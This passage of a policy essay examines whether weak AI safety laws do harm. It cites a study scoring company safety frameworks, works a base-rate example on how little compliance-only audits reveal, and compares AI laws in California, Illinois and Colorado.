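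One argument that weak rules do harm is that a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise less. Companies' safety frameworks were thin even before they became compulsory. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally failed to say how much risk they would tolerate or what would make them pause development. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would still have scored 52 per cent. The criteria reflect the researchers' own view of good risk management, and a low score does not prove that a company is careless. But the results suggest that an auditor could give a company full marks for following a framework that commits it to very little.

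The other danger is that the public will trust an audit more than it deserves. Suppose one developer in five has a serious flaw in its safety measures. An auditor who checks only whether developers followed their own frameworks might pass 98 per cent of the sound ones and 95 per cent of the flawed ones. A developer that passed would then have a 19.5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, compared with 20 per cent before the audit. If the auditor instead tested the safeguards and caught half of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 11 per cent. Newspapers would report both results as "passed an independent audit", and a minister who read this might see no need for a stricter law.

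There is little evidence on whether modest laws lead to stronger ones. California's law came into force without an audit requirement, and within seven months Illinois had copied much of it and added one. The sponsors in Illinois could point to a working example, and two of the largest developers had already accepted the basic duties. Colorado instead replaced the broader AI law it had passed in 2024 with one based mainly on giving people notice. The governor signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law covered many more businesses than the other state laws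 and had attracted more opponents, so the others may have survived because of the same narrowness that makes them look weak.
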